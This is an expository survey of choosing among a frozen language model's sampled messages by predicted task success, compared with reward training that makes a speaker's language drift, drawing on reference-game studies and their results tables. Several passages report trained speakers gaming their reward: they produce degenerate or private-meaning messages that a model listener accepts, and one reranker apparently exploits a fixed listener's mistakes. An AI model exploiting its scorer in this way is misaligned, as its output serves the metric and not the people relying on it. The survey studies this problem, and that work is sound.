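# Choosing among a frozen language model's messages by task success

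## Why reward changes a speaker's language, and the alternative of selection

Reranking is a way to get more useful messages from a language model without retraining it. The model, called the speaker, proposes several messages for the same situation. A separate scorer estimates how well each would work, and the one with the best score goes to the listener, the person or program that has to act on it. The more common way to improve a speaker is reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts the speaker's weights (the numbers that determine what it is likely to write) so that messages followed by success become more probable. This training improves task performance, but the speaker's messages often move away from human language, which researchers call language drift. Reranking is one attempt to improve performance without causing this drift.

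### The reference game

Much of the research uses a small cooperative game, because success in it is easy to count. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, set it out for two players:

1. Both players see the same two pictures.
2. The speaker alone learns which one is the target. The other is the distractor.
3. The speaker sends a description.
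4. The listener reads it and picks a picture.
5. If the pick is the target, both players win; otherwise both lose.

A true description does not always identify the target. In one example, the target shows an owl wearing a hat and sitting in a tree. A caption about the hat is accurate but does not help a person choose, while a caption about the tree does, because the tree appears only in the target.

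Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested how much the choice of caption helps when human speakers and listeners work with pairs of similar pictures. Listeners found the target 81% of the time when the speaker could not see the distractor and sent one of the target's existing captions at random. They found it 97% of the time when the speaker saw both pictures and picked a caption to fit. These numbers are rough because each condition had only 50 rounds, but taking the distractor into account clearly helps.

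The game goes back to the signaling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, in which signals have no meaning until the players settle on one. Players can settle on many different systems of signals, and a system that wins need not look much like a language. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) gave two untrained networks a vocabulary of 100 arbitrary symbols and pictures of 463 kinds of thing, and trained them only on whether they won. One type of speaker ended up using just two symbols, which seemed to mean, roughly, "living" and "not living", and the pair still won 99% of their games.

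### What the reward does to the weights

Now take a speaker that already writes English, because it has learned to caption pictures from human examples, and train it on wins. In each round the speaker samples a message word by word from its own probabilities. The listener picks a picture, and the reward r is +1 for the right one and −1 for the wrong one. The training program then nudges the speaker's weights so as to lower this quantity:

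loss = −r × (log p(word 1) + log p(word 2) + …)

where each p is the probability that the speaker gave to that word, given the picture and the words before it. After a right pick, lowering the loss means making every word of the message more probable in that situation. After a wrong pick it means making every word less probable. The rule goes by the name REINFORCE, and after many thousands of rounds the speaker's habits of wording are whatever the wins have left standing.

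The reward r depends only on the listener's pick, so it doesn't measure whether words keep their English meanings. If the speaker and listener both came to use "dog" for cats and "cat" for dogs, they would earn the same reward as before, and no later round would correct the swap. Language can change most freely with a joint listener, which learns together with the speaker and can adapt to any change the speaker makes. A fixed listener learns from human captions beforehand and then stays unchanged, so a simple swap would lose games. Even so, Andreas and Klein expected problems from optimizing messages heavily against a learned listener. Neural classifiers respond correctly to some very strange inputs, so the search could end in strings that produce the right pick but look like nothing a person would write.

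In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured how reward changes a speaker's language. One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had first learned from human translations. The researchers then trained the pair together on French and German sentences, with no English supplied, and rewarded the first network according to the probability the second assigned to the correct German. They scored translations in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports similar changes in the same game, with a gain of 11.32 points in German and a loss of 10.2 in English.

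One message ended with the word "table" repeated six times. One of the trained models wrote "punk" instead of "child" in 15 of the 35 test sentences whose English reference contained "child", although no training text linked the two words. Presumably the speaker sampled "punk" by chance, the German translation was still correct, and training then reinforced the pairing in both networks.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that a speaker that maximizes only expected reward ends up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring message or messages, even if the reward is perfect. Sullivan and Koller prove a related result in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) for models that write out their reasoning and earn reward only for a correct final answer. They define drift as the KL divergence (a measure,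 here in nats, of how far one probability distribution is from another) between human language and the model's. Supervised training on a fixed set of texts puts an upper limit on drift, but this kind of reward training does not, because the wording on the way to the answer can change without affecting the reward.

That theorem shows that reward allows a speaker's language to drift, but not that reward causes the drift. Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics and asked other language models to guess the final answer from part of the written reasoning. For the Llama and Gemma models, reasoning learned from reward was harder to follow than reasoning learned from examples. For the Qwen model, which could already solve a good share of the problems before training, there was almost no difference. So drift may depend on whether the speaker has to discover something new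 to earn its reward. The evidence comes from one dataset and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and reasoning traces are not quite the same as messages to a partner.

Wording also drifts in commercial systems. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and traces the spread of such creature words to a reward meant only for an optional "Nerdy" personality.

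### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

The 2020 paper by Lazaridou and colleagues classifies language drift by what a message has lost. In an invented example, the target picture shows a boy flying a kite in a field, and the distractor shows the same boy standing in the same field with a ball.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. For example, the speaker might send "kite kite boy up up kite", which is no longer English, though a person may well pick the right picture from it.

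Semantic drift occurs when a speaker's messages stop being literally true of what they describe. For example, the speaker may send the grammatical sentence "The boy is holding an umbrella" when the boy is holding a kite, because the trained listener has learned to interpret "umbrella" as "kite".

Pragmatic drift is a gap between what the trained listener and a human understand by the same message. For example, the speaker sends "The boy is outdoors", which is fluent and true of both pictures. A person can only guess which picture is meant, but the trained listener picks the target every time because the pair learned during training to use this phrase for the kite picture.

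Structural and semantic drift are fairly easy to detect. A text-only language model can estimate how probable a message is as English, and a captioning model can estimate how probable it is as a description of the target. To detect pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues had to recruit people and compare the trained listener's success with theirs. Correcting one kind of drift does not always correct another. When Lee and colleagues added a bonus for probable English to the reward, their translator became fluent again but still lost or changed part of the content.

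### The KL penalty

The main alternative to selection still trains the speaker's weights but penalizes the speaker for drifting from its pretrained original. It subtracts β × log(p_trained / p_original) from the reward for each message, where p_trained and p_original are the probabilities that the speaker in training and the original model assign to the message. Averaged over messages, the log term is the KL divergence between the two models. A larger β keeps the speaker's wording closer to the original's but almost always lowers its reward somewhat.

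The penalty can slow drift without stopping it. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) reran the French–English–German game with newer networks. The English score was 36.3 when the first network was left untouched, 29.6 after plain reward training, and 30.8 with a penalty measured against a separate model of English text. They searched only briefly for good settings, so a different β might have done better. Choosing β is also awkward because runs with the same β can vary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that such runs sometimes finished at quite different distances from the original model.

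### Selection in place of training

Reranking leaves the weights alone and acts on the output. For each turn the procedure is:

1. Draw n candidate messages from the speaker.
2. Give each candidate a score for how likely it is to succeed.
3. Send the candidate with the highest score.
4. Leave the speaker as it was, whatever the outcome.

With the kite pictures and n = 4, the speaker might propose "A boy is standing in a field", "The boy is smiling", "The boy is flying a kite" and "It is a sunny day". The speaker needs no information about the distractor, but the scorer receives both pictures. It might put the chance of a correct pick at 0.97 for the kite message and about one half for the other three, so the system sends the kite message. This selection doesn't change the speaker, which is exactly as likely to propose "It is a sunny day" on the next turn as it was before.

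Selection changes the language the listener receives, since some of the speaker's messages are sent far more often than others. But every message sent is one the speaker could have produced unaided. A caption model that almost never writes "punk" for a child will not start doing so just because the word once happened to work.

Andreas and Klein adopted this procedure mainly for a computational reason. They wanted the description that would make a model listener most likely to choose correctly, but that listener scores whole sentences, and there is no efficient way to search all possible sentences for the best one. Sampling from an ordinary caption model gave them a short list to score. The samples were also in decent English, which they valued as a guard against the strange strings described above. Lazaridou and colleagues later proposed the same idea specifically to counter drift, using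 20 candidates per turn and a scorer that learns from reward. Human listeners did better with the selected messages than with those of a fine-tuned speaker.

### What "frozen" can mean

A speaker is frozen if the task reward never changes its weights. This definition doesn't specify how the speaker was trained earlier, which differs a good deal across published systems.

Some speakers have never been trained on the task. The caption models in Andreas and Klein's work and in the 2020 study learned from captions people wrote for single pictures, so any sensitivity to the distractor has to come from the scorer.

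Other speakers learn the task from human examples and are then frozen. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people bargained over books, hats and balls, and trained a model to imitate them. In one version of their system, the frozen model proposes ten candidate turns and a scoring procedure chooses among them. The model had already learned how people haggle, but without the scoring it gives in too easily. The team trained another version by reinforcement learning and kept its partner fixed, because they had found that updating both agents led them away from human language.

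A speaker can also be a general-purpose language model that receives a written description of the task and no further training. The prompt then helps determine which candidate messages the model produces, so a new prompt can change the language a great deal without changing any weights. Sullivan and Koller cite 2026 work by Zhu and colleagues, who used prompts alone to make language models compress text into a form that the models can still read but people cannot. A general-purpose model has usually also been through reward training for other purposes, and freezing it preserves whatever effects that training had on its wording.

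### Older systems that generate and rank

Producing many sentences and keeping one is an old technique in language generation. In *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge*, Langkilde and Knight (1998) packed the possible phrasings of a meaning into a lattice, a graph in which each path is a sentence, and used statistics from a large body of text to pick a good one. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, used in machine translation, compares candidate translations and keeps the one that agrees best, on average, with the others the model might have produced. Korbak and colleagues mention that it improves substantially on taking the single most probable output. In the alignment of current language models, producing many outputs and keeping the best is known as best-of-n sampling.

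In the 1998 system, the input fixed the meaning and the ranking selected for good English. In a reference game, the frozen speaker already produces good English, so the ranking can select for task success instead. To do this, the scorer must estimate what a listener will do with each sentence.

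## Scoring a message by how a listener would understand it

One way to make that estimate is to build a model of the listener and try each message on it before sending anything. The idea comes from the Rational Speech Acts framework, a theory of human conversation that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In this theory, a speaker chooses words by working out how a listener would interpret them.

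### The Rational Speech Acts framework

The framework starts from an imaginary literal listener, who knows what words mean but doesn't consider why a speaker chose them. On hearing a message, this listener rules out every object the message is false of and treats the rest as equally likely. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives an example with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The word "blue" leaves two objects, each with probability 0.5, while "circle" leaves only the blue circle.

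The speaker has one of the objects in mind and chooses a message u with a probability proportional to

exp(α × (log P_listener(object | u) − cost(u)))

P_listener is the probability the literal listener gives to the intended object after hearing u. The cost is a penalty for messages that take more effort, such as long ones. α controls how strongly the speaker favors the best message. With α = 1 and no costs, the expression reduces to P_listener. A speaker who means the blue circle then says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time, and never says "green" or "square", which don't describe it. With α = 4, the speaker says "circle" 94% of the time.

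Scontras and colleagues show that this formula splits into three factors: whether the message is true of the object, how few other objects it is true of, and how little effort it takes to produce. They match these with three of the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation (quality, quantity and manner). The first factor matters for language drift because a false message gets probability zero, so the speaker would not say "umbrella" for a kite, whatever the reward. But this protection depends on a listener that interprets messages by their literal meanings. A trained network in its place need not give false messages a score of zero.

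The full framework adds a pragmatic listener, who reasons about the speaker. On hearing "blue", this listener reasons that a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", and so gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4. A speaker can leave out what this listener would infer, but only if the real listener makes the same inferences. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), which applies the framework to alerts in a time-critical task, treats this as the one assumption the approach depends on. Reranking usually needs only the literal listener and a speaker who chooses messages for that listener.

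### From four words to any sentence

A speaker can score every message when it has only four words to choose from, but not when it writes sentences, because a vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10^24 possible strings of eight words. A search can still handle a large space if the score builds up piece by piece. For example, a captioning model's probability for a sentence is a product with one factor for each word, so a search can extend the promising beginnings and drop the others. The score from Andreas and Klein's listener doesn't break up in this way. Given only "The boy is holding a", the listener may be unable to tell which picture is meant, and the next word can reverse its judgement.

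Their system therefore samples captions from one network and scores them with another. Both networks learned from a collection of 10,020 clip-art scenes with up to six human captions each:

1. The literal speaker receives a single scene, without the distractor, and writes a caption for it.
2. The literal listener receives a caption and two scenes, and gives each scene a probability. In training, one scene was the one the caption described and the other was a random scene from the collection.

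Neither network needed recordings of people playing the game, which are much scarcer than captions. In each game the system draws 100 captions from the literal speaker and sends the one with the highest score. Drawing 1,000 captions worked only slightly better.

The obvious score is the listener's probability for the target, but it can favour the strange strings described earlier. This listener received each caption as a set of short word sequences, so a jumble containing the right sequences could plausibly get a high score. Sampling from the captioner makes such strings rare without excluding them. If the captioner gives a garbled string a probability of 0.0001, that string will turn up in only about one batch of 100 in every hundred. For the batches in which it does turn up, Andreas and Klein added the speaker's own probability to the score:

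score = p_speaker^λ × p_listener^(1−λ)

Here p_speaker is the probability that the captioner would write this caption for the target, and p_listener is the probability that the model listener would pick the target after reading it. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only p_listener counts, to 1, where only p_speaker does.

### How the weight λ decides

Suppose the batch contains three captions. The first two columns give invented probabilities for each caption, and the other columns give its scores at three values of λ, with the winning score for each value in bold.

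| Caption | p_speaker | p_listener | λ = 0 | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.498 | **0.447** |
| Specific | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.900 | **0.868** | 0.367 |
| Garbled | 0.0001 | 0.97 | **0.970** | 0.807 | 0.010 |

With no weight on the speaker, the garbled caption wins because the listener scores it slightly higher than the others. With equal weights, the generic caption wins, although the listener can only guess what it refers to. The specific caption wins when the speaker's weight, λ, is between about 0.01 and 0.37.

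A weight as small as 0.02 makes a difference because the two probabilities vary on very different scales. From the specific caption to the garbled one, the logarithm of p_speaker falls by 7.3, while the logarithm of p_listener rises by only 0.07. Even when multiplied by 0.02, the fall is about twice the rise.

Andreas and Klein's captions also become more generic as λ increases. For one pair of scenes, the system chose "a hamburger on the ground" at λ = 0, "mike is holding the burger" at 0.1 and "the airplane is in the sky" at 0.2.

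They used human ratings to set λ. People judged ten captions for each of 100 pairs of scenes, and the researchers worked out which caption each λ would have selected. Relying on the listener alone gave the highest success but less fluent English. At λ = 0.02, average fluency was 4.8 out of 5, the same as the unmodified captioner's, and success hardly fell. These ratings come from the development set, the scenes used for tuning. The final test measured only success.

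### Results with human listeners

For the final test, people read a caption and chose between two scenes. In one set of 200 pairs, each pair had up to four objects that appeared in only one of the two scenes. In a harder set of 200, each pair had exactly one. Guessing would succeed half the time.

| How the system produced the caption | All pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain captioning | 64% | 53% |
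| Contrastive baseline | 69% | 58% |
| Candidates scored by speaker and listener | 81% | 68% |

The contrastive baseline is a captioner trained with an earlier method for making descriptions distinguish their targets. Selection beat it by 12 points on all pairs and 10 on the hard ones. The comparison with plain captioning is more relevant to a frozen speaker, because the same captioner wrote the candidates in both cases. It could already write captions that would work, but it could not identify them. Another network, trained to imitate the selected captions directly, lost most of the gain.

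The system also changed its description of a scene to suit the distractor. With one distractor, it wrote that Mike was holding a baseball bat, and with another, that a snake was slithering away from the children. A successful caption can still contain errors, because the listener's score rewards identifying the scene. Andreas and Klein point to a caption about a dog standing beside Jenny that identified its scene but did not describe it quite correctly.

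The test was also fairly easy in some respects. It used only two pictures, and the networks received lists of the objects and actions in each scene, so neither had to recognize anything in an image.

### Sampled messages as a stand-in for a language

Sampling from a speaker can also help a model understand messages. For *Colors in Context* (2017), Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues collected 948 games in which one person described a colour patch so that another could pick it out of three. People chose correctly in 97% of rounds when the colours were far apart and in 83% when all three were close.

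The researchers then built a pragmatic listener for these descriptions. Such a listener has to compare the message it received with the endless set of other messages the speaker could have sent. So their model drew eight descriptions for each of the three colours from a trained speaker network, added the actual message, and treated those 25 as the only possible messages. It repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results.

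In one round the patches were an ordinary blue, a bright cyan and a brown, and the human speaker wrote "blue" for the ordinary blue. The basic listener network gave the cyan a probability of 91%. The speaker network's sampled descriptions of the ordinary blue included "true blue" and "light blue", but even these led the basic listener to choose the cyan. The pragmatic listener took into account that a speaker who meant the cyan would have had many good options, while one who meant the ordinary blue had few besides "blue", and it gave the ordinary blue 68%.

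The overall gain was modest. The best combined model identified 86.98% of colours in the final test, against 85.08% for the basic listener and 91.08% for people. On the development set, reasoning over sampled alternatives raised accuracy only from 83.30% to 83.95%. Mixing in the speaker network's output helped more. The basic listener predicted a colour from the words alone, while the speaker network took all three patches as input and could interpret "drab" relative to a brighter green. A scorer for reranking also needs the alternatives as input, because whether a description works depends on them.

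Monroe and colleagues also found that weighting the speaker's descriptions by the listener's judgement barely changed their language. Messages averaged 2.0 words for distant colours and 3.7 for close ones before and after weighting, and the share containing comparatives such as "darker" moved by less than one percentage point. However, their speaker already saw the distractors, so the listener had less to correct than in Andreas and Klein's game.

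*(RSA)²* (2025) brings the same technique to figurative language, with a large language model supplying 50 alternative remarks for each situation.

### Where the listener comes from

Several systems after Andreas and Klein's calculated the listener's probabilities from the captioning model itself instead of using a separate listener. They favoured words that were likely for the target and unlikely for the distractors. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (Fried, Ou and Krojer, 2023) again used a separate listener, CLIP, which is a network trained to judge how well a picture and a text match. The task was to write captions that would pick out one photograph among ten very similar ones.

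Their score has the same form as Andreas and Klein's, except that λ weights the listener. They also apply it while the caption is being written. At each step the captioner generates 256 partial captions, and the 16 with the best scores go on to the next word. People found the right photograph 65.7% of the time with these captions, compared with 48.7% for plain captions and 81.7% for human-written ones. Average fluency fell from 4.80 to 4.07 out of 5.

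The comparison with one of the captioner-only methods shows that a model listener's success can be a misleading guide to how well people will do. Fried and colleagues tuned both methods to maximize the success of a third network, ALBEF, which had no part in writing the captions. ALBEF found the target about 77% of the time with either method, more often than it did with human captions. People succeeded only 54.0% of the time with the captioner-only method. When the researchers tuned that method to be about as fluent as the CLIP one, people's success rose to 63.7%, close to the 65.7% for CLIP. With 100 sets of photographs and three people judging each caption, a two-point gap doesn't mean much. CLIP's clearer benefit is that tuning for ALBEF's success damaged the captions less.

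Using the listener to guide the writing is also a stronger intervention than reranking, because it can produce a sentence that the captioner would rarely have written by itself. When Fried and colleagues used CLIP only to choose among complete captions, ALBEF's success was 65.4%, roughly halfway between 54.2% for plain captions and 77.3% for guidance at every word. So restricting messages to the speaker's ordinary outputs reduced the gain here, at least by this automatic measure.

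### Large language models as proposer and listener

A general-purpose language model can play both speaker and listener if it gets a different prompt for each. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests this with a party game. The speaker sees a scale between two opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", and a target number from 0 to 100, then gives a clue of a few words. The listener uses the clue to guess the number. For example, "early winter" led people to guess about 76 on a scale from hot to cold when the target was 70.

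The procedure considers 32 candidate clues from the speaker model. For each clue, a language model acting as listener estimates how probable the target number is. The system then samples one clue with probability proportional to p_speaker × p_listener. This product weights the speaker and listener equally, as λ = 0.5 does in Andreas and Klein's score, but sampling means a clue without the highest score can still be chosen.

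The main test used 100 problems, with clues written by Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model. The table gives the average distance between the guess and the target, so lower is better. "Reasoned" clues are those the model wrote after working through the problem step by step.

| Clue | People guessing | Llama3 70B guessing | Qwen3 32B guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 15.48 | 15.18 | 14.39 |
| Plain, selected | 11.92 | 9.87 | 7.66 |
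| Reasoned | 14.23 | 12.74 | 12.25 |
| Reasoned, selected | 11.61 | 8.62 | 6.79 |
| Written by a person | 8.98 | 8.54 | 9.85 |

Selection helped every kind of listener, including people, and it helped more than step-by-step reasoning did. For plain clues, selection cut the error by 47% when Qwen guessed, 35% when Llama guessed and 23% when people guessed. Qwen did better with the selected clues than with human ones, but people still did best with clues from other people.

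Part of this pattern probably comes from Qwen judging clues that Qwen wrote. The gap between Llama and people suggests that language models also share some ways of interpreting clues that people don't use. The human clues were a demanding standard too, because the researchers had in effect reranked them by collecting several for each problem and keeping the one that worked best with human guessers.

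The improvement was uneven across clues. For a target of 60 between "short" and "long", people placed the plain clue, "jeans", at 84, the selected clue, "novella", at 49, and the human clue, "Hollywood movie", at 59. For a target of 65 between "art" and "commerce", selection chose a worse clue, replacing "advertising", which people placed at 64.6, with "branding", which they placed at 74.5.

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) cites a body of work in which language models do substantially better as listeners than as speakers. This could explain why a model's judgement as a listener would improve on its own choice as a speaker, since the model may recognize a clear message that it would seldom have written first. The paper describes the combination as a bounded pragmatic speaker, a term from Khanh Nguyen. The probability of a message is proportional to the base speaker's probability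 times the listener's, as in the party game. Two of the failures Nguyen lists apply directly to reranking: the base speaker may not propose a good message, or the listener may misjudge the ones it does propose.

The evidence so far points more to the second. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) tested the two jobs separately. In its reference game, a language model proposes descriptions of the target without considering the distractors. A language model then judges whether each description is true of each object, and ordinary code calculates the share of distractors that each description rules out. If none rules out all of them, the proposer adds detail to the best descriptions, for up to five rounds. This design restores the literal listener of the original theory, with an explicit check on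 truth.

The complete systems were accurate and often beat simpler ones. But across this game and two tests of interpretation, Tsvilodub and colleagues found the proposers more reliable than the evaluators. The evaluators did better at intuitive judgements than at formal ones. Proposing more candidates can't fix a weak evaluator, because the evaluator still has to pick the right one.

The approach extends to messages with no single correct interpretation. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a system by Liu and colleagues in which a language model proposes several things to say and separate calls to the model simulate how each would come across. Human judges preferred its output to that of simpler versions.

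All these scorers rate a message by whether the listener will understand it. Understanding is nearly the whole task in a reference game, but it may be only part of a longer task. In *CRAFT*, three language models each see a different side of a block structure and tell a fourth what to build. Nath and colleagues tested 15 models and found that better individual messages did not guarantee a better structure. A clear instruction can contribute nothing, for instance if another model has just given it. A scorer based on understanding would still rate that instruction highly, while one trained on the progress of the building could learn to give it a low score.

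## Learning the scorer from task reward

A scorer can also learn which messages to prefer from the results of the task. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this in 2020, for situations with plenty of ordinary English to learn from but no record of people doing the task. They trained a speaker on human captions, then used wins and losses in the reference game to train a separate network to choose which captions to send. They also trained other speakers directly on the same reward and tested all of them with people. The study is therefore the main evidence that selecting among a speaker's messages preserves its language better than training the speaker on the reward, although the comparison has some gaps.

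### The game and the captioner

The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a collection of clip-art scenes that Andreas and Klein had also used. Lazaridou and colleagues kept 10% of the scenes for testing and made 1,000 easy pairs and 1,000 difficult pairs from them, where the two pictures in a difficult pair are more alike. People given a randomly chosen human caption found the target 92% of the time on easy pairs. The difficult pairs matter more because the easy ones leave little room for improvement.

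The speaker is a small captioning network. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, converts the target picture into a list of numbers. A one-layer recurrent network then writes a caption word by word from a vocabulary of 2,685 words. As in Andreas and Klein's system, the speaker never receives the distractor.

The listener converts the message and both pictures into lists of numbers and picks the picture that better matches the message. The first set of experiments used a joint listener. The researchers also trained a fixed listener on human captions. For each pair of pictures, they chose the target's caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions.

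### Choosing a caption as the action

With the captioner frozen, each training game runs as follows:

1. The captioner writes 20 captions for the target.
2. The reranker, which receives both pictures, gives each caption a probability of being sent.
3. The system sends one caption, and the listener picks a picture.
4. REINFORCE adjusts the reranker's weights according to the reward, +1 or −1.

The update rule is the one described earlier for training a speaker, except that it applies to one choice among 20 sentences and not to every word:

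loss = −r × log p(caption sent)

Suppose an untrained reranker gives each of the four captions in the kite example a probability of 25%. It happens to send "The boy is flying a kite", and the listener picks the right picture. The update raises that caption's score and lowers the other three. Real training takes much smaller steps, but if the scores moved by the full size of the gradient, the kite caption's probability would rise from 25% to 48%. If the reranker had instead sent "It is a sunny day" and the listener had picked the wrong picture, that caption's probability would have fallen to 11%.

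A caption that leaves the listener guessing loses as often as it wins, so its rewards cancel out over many games, while the kite caption's rewards add up. The reranker scores a caption by its words, so a win with one kite caption also changes the scores of other captions that mention a kite.

### Two ways to score a caption

Lazaridou and colleagues built two rerankers that both represent a caption as a bag of words, which ignores word order. The part that learns from reward therefore cannot distinguish "Mike kicks Jenny" from "Jenny kicks Mike", so good grammar has to come from the captioner.

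In the formulas below, s is a caption, u is the pair of pictures, t indicates which picture is the target, and u_t is the target picture. The sign ∝ means "proportional to".

The product of experts multiplies two probabilities for each caption:

p(sending s) ∝ p(s | u, t)^λf × p(s | u_t)^λs

The first factor is learned. It combines the two pictures into a single list of numbers, measures how well each caption matches that list, and turns the results into probabilities across the 20 captions. The second factor is the frozen captioner's probability for the caption, rescaled so that the 20 candidates add up to 1. The first factor's weight, λf, is always 1. When the second factor's weight, λs, is 1, the two factors count equally. When λs is 0, the captioner still writes the candidates, but its probabilities don't affect the choice among them.

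The noisy channel starts from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a caption given a target to the probability of the target given a caption:

p(s | u, t) = p(t | s, u) × p(s | u) / p(t | u)

The denominator is the same for every caption, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The term p(s | u) is the probability of the caption given both pictures, but the captioner can only take one. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore use its probability for the target picture:

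p(sending s) ∝ p(t | s, u) × p(s | u_t)

This substitution departs from strict Bayesian reasoning, because p(s | u) shouldn't depend on which picture is the target. The result has the same form as Andreas and Klein's score with equal weights on speaker and listener. Their listener model learned from human captions before the game, while the speaker here learns its model of the listener, p(t | s, u), from reward.

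The learned part of the noisy channel scores how well the caption matches each picture separately, then converts the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A caption therefore gives the target a high probability only if it matches the target better than it matches the distractor. If "The boy is flying a kite" scores 4 for the target and 1 for the distractor, the target gets a probability of 0.95. If "The boy is outdoors" scores 3 for both, the target gets 0.5.

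The product of experts gives each caption one score for the whole situation, with no upper limit. If "The boy is outdoors" has often worked in similar situations, training can keep raising its score. The noisy channel's learned factor cannot exceed 1, so a perfectly clear caption gets at most twice the weight of one that leaves the listener guessing. The product of experts can therefore adapt more to the listener it was trained with, which can help or hurt.

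### Success with the trained listener and with people

The researchers compared the rerankers with four other kinds of speaker:

- The reward-only speaker learned no English. It began with 100 meaningless symbols and learned only from the game.
- The plain captioner ignored the game. It either took the most probable word at each step (greedy captioning) or wrote 20 captions and sent the most probable one.
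- The fine-tuned speaker began as the captioner, and REINFORCE then changed its weights, with or without a KL penalty.
- The multi-task speaker learned captioning and the game at the same time, with a weight λs on captioning.

They collected 400 human annotations for each speaker. The table gives success on the difficult pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
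|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98% | – | 50% |
| Captioner, greedy | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captioner, most probable of 20 | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Fine-tuned, no KL penalty | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 79% | 77% | 69% |
| Multi-task, λs = 0.1 | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Multi-task, λs = 1 | 90% | 69% | 69% |
| Product of experts, λs = 0 | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Product of experts, λs = 1 | 91% | 83% | 78% |
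| Noisy channel | 83% | 84% | 86% |

Success with the joint listener is a poor predictor of success with people. The reward-only speaker was nearly perfect with its joint listener, but its messages were useless to people. Every speaker whose captioning weights changed under reward did better than the plain captioner with its own listener but worse with people.

The noisy channel did best with people, at 86%. The human-written captions that the word-overlap rule selected scored about the same, at 87%. The gain came from choosing among 20 captions with the distractor in view, not just from drawing 20, since the captioner that sent the most probable of 20 scored only 77%.

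The evidence for the product of experts is weaker. With 400 annotations, a result near 80% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the difference between the product of experts' 81% and the captioner's 78% could easily be due to chance. Among the systems that wrote their own captions, Lazaridou and colleagues mark only the noisy channel's gain over greedy captioning as statistically significant. The 11-point gap between the product of experts' results with the joint listener and with people also suggests that much of what it learned was specific to that listener.

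### How far the wording moved

The researchers then measured the messages themselves. In the table, log p(m) is a message's log probability under a text-only language model, and log p(m | i) is its log probability under a captioning model. Values closer to zero mean the message is more probable. The last two columns show how much the messages overlap with human captions of the target, first in single words and then in three-word sequences.

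| Speaker | log p(m) | log p(m \| i) | Words | Three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, greedy | −8.63 | −7.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Captioner, most probable of 20 | −8.71 | −7.77 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuned, no KL penalty | −442.00 | −279.55 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Multi-task, λs = 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Product of experts, λs = 0 | −10.18 | −8.79 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
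| Noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

After fine-tuning without a KL penalty, the captioner no longer wrote coherent English. One of its messages begins "it is camping" and repeats the last word over and over. A message's log probability is the sum of its words' log probabilities, so long messages like this have very large negative values. The multi-task speaker used plenty of relevant words but put them together badly, as in "mike is jenny on the the tent". For the same picture, the noisy channel chose "jenny is wearing a funny hat".

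As Lazaridou and colleagues acknowledge, the rerankers have a built-in advantage on log p(m | i), because a captioning model generates their candidates and a captioning model also computes the score. Overlap with human captions is a more independent check. On that measure, the noisy channel matches or slightly exceeds greedy captioning, but it scores lower than the same captioner does when it sends the most probable of its 20 captions.

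These measures account for only part of the difference in human success. The KL penalty brought the fine-tuned speaker's log p(m) to within two points of the noisy channel's, but people did 17 points worse with its messages. The multi-task speaker's messages were less probable English than the penalized speaker's, but people did slightly better with them. So most of the difference between the penalized speaker and the noisy channel must come from how well the message identifies the picture, where the noisy channel had an advantage unrelated to drift.

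### Training against a fixed listener

To stop speaker and listener from settling on private meanings together, the researchers retrained four of the speakers against the fixed listener.

| Speaker | People, after training with joint listener | Fixed listener, after training with it | People, after training with fixed listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, KL penalty | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Multi-task, λs = 0.1 | 71% | 80% | 68% |
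| Product of experts, λs = 0 | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Noisy channel | 86% | 88% | 87% |

The fixed listener helped the fine-tuned speaker and the product of experts but made little difference to the noisy channel, perhaps because the noisy channel had picked up few private meanings. The product of experts still scored seven points higher with the fixed listener than with people, so it had probably learned to exploit some of that listener's mistakes.

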